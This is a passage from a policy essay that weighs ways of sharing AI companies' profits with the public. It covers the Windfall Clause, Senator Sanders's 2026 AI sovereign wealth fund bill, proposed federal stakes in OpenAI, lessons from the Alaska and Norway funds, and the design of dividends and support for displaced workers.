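In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign binding contracts now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became a large share of the world's output. A company might agree because such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs little today.

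One of their illustrative schedules takes nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would pay:

1% × $900 billion + 20% × $1 trillion = $209 billion

Shared among 8.2 billion people, that would be about $25 each. A company with a profit of $90 billion would pay nothing, even if its systems had already put many people out of work.

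The windfall clause could help people in poor countries, whom a national dividend would normally exclude. But it only works if somebody can enforce it against one of the richest companies in history. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company instead. A state could make the clause harder to drop by writing it into its contracts with the company and letting foreign governments or charities sue if the company broke it.

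### Senator Sanders's bill

The most detailed plan for public ownership is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robots or very large AI models, so chipmakers would have to pay as well as labs.

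Each company would issue free shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so someone who had owned 10 per cent of it would then own 5 per cent. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, points out that the bill would override company bylaws and the shareholder votes that new shares usually require.

The $200 million threshold creates a cliff. A company worth $3 billion with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing. If it sold $2 million more, its owners would lose shares worth $1.5 billion. The bill treats companies under common control as one, so owners couldn't escape simply by splitting a company up, but they would have a strong reason to keep its AI sales below the threshold. A stake that rose gradually with sales would avoid the cliff.

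A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. AT&T had about two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s, so 90 days looks unrealistic for a company like Google.

### The seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would confirm them.

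| Seat | Who submits the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labour | Senate majority leader |
| Management of large public funds | Speaker of the House |
| AI development or governance | Senate majority leader |
| Privacy | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

No more than four members could belong to the same party. Sanders's office describes the lists of names as bipartisan, but minority parties wouldn't submit any. For five of the seats, the leaders would only have to consult the other party's senior member on the relevant committee. The labour seat is the closest thing to a seat for disadvantaged groups, but a trade unionist may know little about disabled people who can't work or families on benefits.

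The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put these aims ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders told Roll Call that the representatives could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). But with exactly half of the votes, they could block a proposal but not pass one alone. The five aims also don't include reducing inequality, so the founding law of a state programme should add that.

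The commission would have trouble hiring people who understand the companies. Its staff could earn less than $200,000 a year, while their counterparts at the labs receive many times that in stock. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies, and would have to wait five years before working for one. These are sensible rules against industry capture, but they would make experts even harder to hire.

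A president may also be able to dismiss the commissioners at will, even though the bill allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The protection might still survive for the commissioners, because the court didn't fully define executive power and a body that votes shares differs from one that writes and enforces regulations, but a designer shouldn't count on it.

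Congress could also require a supermajority, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. If the AI commission needed five votes to act, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. This rule would make it harder for a president to use the shares for political ends, but also harder for the commission to respond quickly to a dangerous decision.

The fund could also go in the Federal Reserve System, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day. A House bill described by Rep. McGarvey's office (2025) would have set up within the Federal Reserve a commission to study a sovereign wealth fund, so that the commission would be independent. But the court based the governors' protection on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, and might not extend it to people who manage shares in AI companies.

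### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the value of the fund at $7 trillion. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year. With about 342 million Americans, that comes to:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020 a person

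OpenAI has discussed giving the government a much smaller stake of 5 per cent. At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and the same payout rate would yield about $2.1 billion a year, or $6 a person. The table also includes a 5 per cent stake in every company the bill covers. Its last two columns compare the middle payment with two yearly incomes.

| Public stake | If valuations halve | At mid-2026 valuations | If valuations double | Share of a $16,000 income | Share of a $160,000 income |
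|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all covered companies | $510 | $1,020 | $2,050 | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| 5% of all covered companies | $51 | $102 | $205 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $3 | $6 | $12 | 0.04% | 0.004% |

An extra $1,020 would matter to someone living on $16,000, but it would replace only about nine days' pay for someone who lost a $40,000 job. Paying everyone the $40,000 guaranteed income discussed earlier would require a fund 39 times as large.

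Even $1,020 is far from certain. Congress would have to vote for the money every year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion on its half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, which is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 index paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged to Roll Call that many AI firms don't make a profit yet. If they paid dividends anyway, they would have less to invest.

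The bill could let the fund sell, say, 2 per cent of its shares a year and pay out the proceeds. That would make the payments more dependable in the early years, but the public would gradually give up some of its votes.

### The president's idea and OpenAI's offer

In February 2025, Donald Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but an executive order can't create one, and no formal federal fund existed by June 2026. That month he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the AI companies. Nolan (2026) describes support for the idea among both Trump's followers and progressive Democrats. Polls on the idea would be hard to interpret unless respondents were told the size of the stake, since "a stake for the public" could mean half the votes on a company's board or $6 a year.

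The administration hadn't settled how such a stake would work. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) lists government representatives on company boards, special taxes, and federal funding in return for shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

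In 2025, Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Shares worth $42.6 billion, spread equally over about 73 million children, would give each child a one-time sum of roughly $580. Children couldn't withdraw the money until they turned 18, and a 55-year-old call-centre worker who lost her job would get nothing. A sovereign wealth fund could pay her, but it would also give officials control of a much larger block of shareholder votes.

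OpenAI's offer became public in early July. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the government would hold the shares through a new public wealth vehicle and pay no cash for them. OpenAI wanted other labs to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told Sanders privately that he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but couldn't support a 50 per cent stake (Fortune (2026)).

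OpenAI may have had other motives. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the company made the offer while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says Altman may have wanted Trump's friendship or government contracts. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that the companies may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. A deal that serves a company's interests can still be good for the public, but these motives are a reason to keep the stake separate from decisions about contracts and model releases.

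The talks had not produced a public stake when Hornstein reported, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, that some large public pension plans would profit from the AI boom long before politicians' proposals took effect. Those gains will help retired teachers and firefighters, and perhaps the taxpayers who fund their pensions, but they do little for people who never had a job with a pension.

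### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. This fund and the July offer both leave the government to decide how much of the return to pay out in cash.

Anthropic has listed a wider range of measures. In October 2025 it published economists' ideas for responding to different speeds of disruption, including taxes on compute or on the tokens that models produce. The ideas for the fastest disruption included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. According to Axios, a later paper supports "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. "Pre-distributive" means people would own assets and receive the income directly, instead of waiting for the government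 to tax other owners and pass on the money.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a June 2026 essay that a significant fraction of workers would probably need long-term income support after a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour. He suggested funding it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. These taxes could raise far more than a 5 per cent stake, but companies would owe nothing until Congress enacted them.

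### Fifty years of the Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income in a permanent fund. Since 1982 almost every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill.

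Alaska's dividend has reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that it kept between 15,000 and 25,000 people a year above the poverty line, in a state of about 740,000. It helps large, poor families most, because each child gets a payment. Because the dividend counts as income, it would make some people lose benefits, and Alaska makes up for part of that loss. A national dividend would need the same protection, since a disabled American who has more than $2,000 in savings can lose Supplemental Security Income.

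Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to have made people stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Total employment may have held up because people spend their dividends locally, which creates jobs. But $1,000 or $2,000 a year is too little to live on, so we can't infer from Alaska how people would respond to a dividend that replaced most of a wage.

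A trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, comes closer. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with people who received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment were about 2 percentage points less likely to work, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. This is a drawback in an economy short of workers, but it matters much less if AI has already reduced demand for the work these people do.

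Alaska's experience is less encouraging, because the legislature spent most of the state fund's 2025 payout on public services. The fund has over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, and also uses a 5 per cent payout rule. Each resident got $1,000, but would have got roughly $6,000 if the whole payout had gone to residents. If Congress divided Sanders's payout in the same way, Americans would receive about $170 each.

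The cuts began in 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend after oil revenue collapsed. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising dividends of about $3,000, and made deep cuts to the state university and other services to help pay for them. Poor Alaskans can lose either way, since they depend most on the dividend and the services. A smaller dividend also costs them a larger share of their income than an income tax would, but Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980.

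### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax and owns part of many oil and gas fields. The money goes into a fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government transfers money from the fund to the national budget, where it pays for roughly a quarter of public spending, rather than paying it directly to citizens. Norway has little poverty by international standards, but it also has high taxes, strong unions and generous benefits, so it is hard to tell how much of the low poverty is due to the fund.

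By convention, the government spends about 3 per cent of the fund in an average year, and more in a recession. At that rate, Sanders's fund would pay out $210 billion a year, or about $610 a person. The lower rate makes the payments less likely to use up the fund over time. Some American funds also pay for services. Texas and New Mexico have used theirs mainly for education, as Fortune (2026) reports.

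Norway's fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, so a bad year for Norwegian business doesn't hurt both jobs and the country's savings. It still lost 14 per cent in 2022. Owning small stakes doesn't keep the fund free of political pressure either. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules during a review, partly because ministers feared the rules could force it to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. A fund can become so dependent on a few companies that its owner hesitates to apply its ethical rules to them.

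### A state that profits from what it regulates

An American fund that owned half of every AI company would face this conflict constantly. Suppose a regulator wants to delay a dangerous model for six months, and AI shares fall by 10 per cent in response. The fund would lose $700 billion and its yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 a person. Everyone in the country would have a small financial reason to oppose the delay.

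Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and sometimes takes them to court (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that such a government would never let the companies fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money.

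Taxes already give the government an interest in the companies' success, and it still regulates them, but 342 million people don't get a yearly cheque that rises and falls with corporate tax revenue. The designer can weaken the link between the fund and regulation by keeping the regulator out of the fund's affairs and averaging the payout over five or more years. With a five-year average, a 10 per cent fall would cut the next payment by only about $20.

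A president might also use the shares to reward or punish companies. The government already has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions, and SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that a stake in AI labs could help the White House influence their research and products. A minority group might have reason to fear a president who could put pressure on the maker of a widely used chatbot. Sanders's bill would make the commission publish its votes every quarter, which would reveal open interference but not private pressure.

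The state could avoid much of this danger by owning shares without votes. When the government acquired 9.9 per cent of Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But this would leave the public without control, and Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful decisions as well as profit from good ones. As a compromise, the fund could have no vote on products or speech but a veto over a few listed matters, such as moving the company abroad to avoid its obligations.

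### Investment, lawsuits and falling share prices

A large stake can discourage investment. Sanders's bill would discourage it more than the label "one-time" tax suggests, because whenever a company issued new shares to raise money or pay staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the Treasury owns half. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, and the Treasury gets an equal number for free. For the original private owners to break even, the data centre has to add $20 billion to the company's value: $10 billion to cover the new investors' shares and $10 billion to cover the Treasury's. Many useful projects would not meet this higher threshold, which would be only $10 billion without the matching rule.

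Defenders of the bill could reply that companies would still build the most valuable projects, and that slower growth would give workers time to adjust. Someone who cares mainly about the poorest might accept slower growth for that reason, but the fund would also grow more slowly. Alternatively, the state could take its shares once and let later investment dilute all shareholders equally, including the public. The state would then own a smaller share of each company, but the company might be worth more.

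Shareholders would almost certainly sue. They could argue that the bill takes their property without the compensation the Constitution requires, or that it is a direct tax, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. The bill calls the tax an excise tax to avoid the second problem. Before Sanders published his text, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that neither Trump's idea nor Sanders's had a clear legal mechanism. A case could take years, during which nobody would receive anything.

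DeHaven also argues that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, which is not true of AI companies' shares. Sanders answers that AI depends on humanity's collective knowledge, but that may not persuade a court. A state programme has a stronger legal claim if its contracts reserve the public's shares from the start.

Share prices can also fall quickly. International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) describes a sell-off that became apparent five months after Sanders published his estimate. His $7 trillion estimate for the fund implies that the companies he would cover are worth $14 trillion. If all of the $6 trillion loss had fallen on those companies, the fund would have shrunk to $4 trillion and the yearly payment from $1,020 to about $580 per person. Sanders's office maintains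 that the companies would bear any losses, and the Treasury wouldn't lose money because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But families that had come to rely on the payments would lose more than two-fifths of that income.

An AI fund should sell some of its AI shares over time and buy a mix of other assets, as Norway invests its oil revenue in shares around the world. The fund would lose some votes by selling, so it could keep just enough shares in each AI company to protect its vetoes.

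### Equal payments and support for displaced workers

A flat payment is easy to run. Officials only need to check that recipients are real people who live in the country, so they have little chance to accuse them of fraud, and recipients don't have to explain their personal circumstances. But billionaires get the payment too. If the $350 billion went only to the poorest fifth of Americans, each would receive about $5,100 instead of $1,020.

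Targeting by income also causes errors, as the benefits scandals described earlier show. People on irregular wages move above and below the limit, and some never apply. A government can get part of the effect of targeting by paying everybody and taxing the payment as income. Someone whose top tax rate is 37 per cent would keep about $640 of a $1,020 payment, while someone too poor to owe income tax would keep it all.

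Neither payment would be enough for someone who has just lost her livelihood. McKinsey's highest estimate, mentioned earlier, was that 16 million Americans might have to leave declining occupations over a decade. If each received $30,000 a year for two years, the state would support about 3.2 million people at any time, costing $96 billion a year. The remaining $254 billion would still pay everyone $740. Everyone else would give up $280 to protect those who lose the most, and most would probably accept that if they didn't know whose job would go next.

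Workers shouldn't have to prove that they lost their jobs to AI to get this support. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme required groups of workers to show that foreign trade had cost them their jobs before it would help them. It stopped taking new groups in 2022. Extra support could instead begin automatically, with triggers like those suggested earlier for reviews but set for each occupation or region. The US already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate is high.

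Trade Adjustment Assistance also tested wage insurance. A displaced worker aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, capped at $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Wage insurance suits a period when people can still find other jobs. If AI can do nearly all work, there may be no new wage to top up, and the state would need to provide long-term income support.

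The government shouldn't rely only on its fund of AI shares to pay for emergency support. If AI does very well, profits may rise as wages fall, and the fund will have money when workers need it. But if the AI boom collapses and causes a recession, people will lose their jobs just as the fund shrinks. The legal right to support should therefore be backed by the whole national budget, with the fund as one source of money.

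### Why a dividend alone doesn't secure influence

Someone can receive a dividend large enough to buy food and still have no say over the system that pays it. The commission would cast the public's votes, and she could remove its members only by electing a different president and Congress. The private owners would keep the other half of the companies and could use the much larger payments they receive to lobby the president and Congress.

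A dividend could even weaken her position. As explained earlier, a government that gets its income from AI shares depends less on her work and taxes, and it can threaten to cut her payment. Alaskans have been able to fight over their dividend because they have competitive elections and independent courts. A dividend wouldn't create those institutions or keep them in place.

If the state gave people shares in an AI company directly, poor households would be under pressure to sell them. Russia had this problem with a similar policy. From 1992 its government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash and inflation was high, and managers and wealthy buyers gained control of the companies. The law could forbid people to sell or borrow against their AI shares while still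 letting them receive the income and vote.

Most people, however, would not study the ballot papers of 20 AI companies. They could instead elect some of the fund's trustees, or let a union or a disability organisation vote for them and take their votes back at any time. A citizens' assembly like the one described earlier could decide how the fund votes on the largest questions, such as replacing a whole class of workers.

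The payments need stronger protection than Alaska's dividend has. The founding law could make them automatic unless a majority in the legislature votes openly to cut them. The state's contracts with AI companies could also require the companies to pay part of the public's share directly into people's accounts. People abroad would still depend on what the government had agreed to reserve for other countries.
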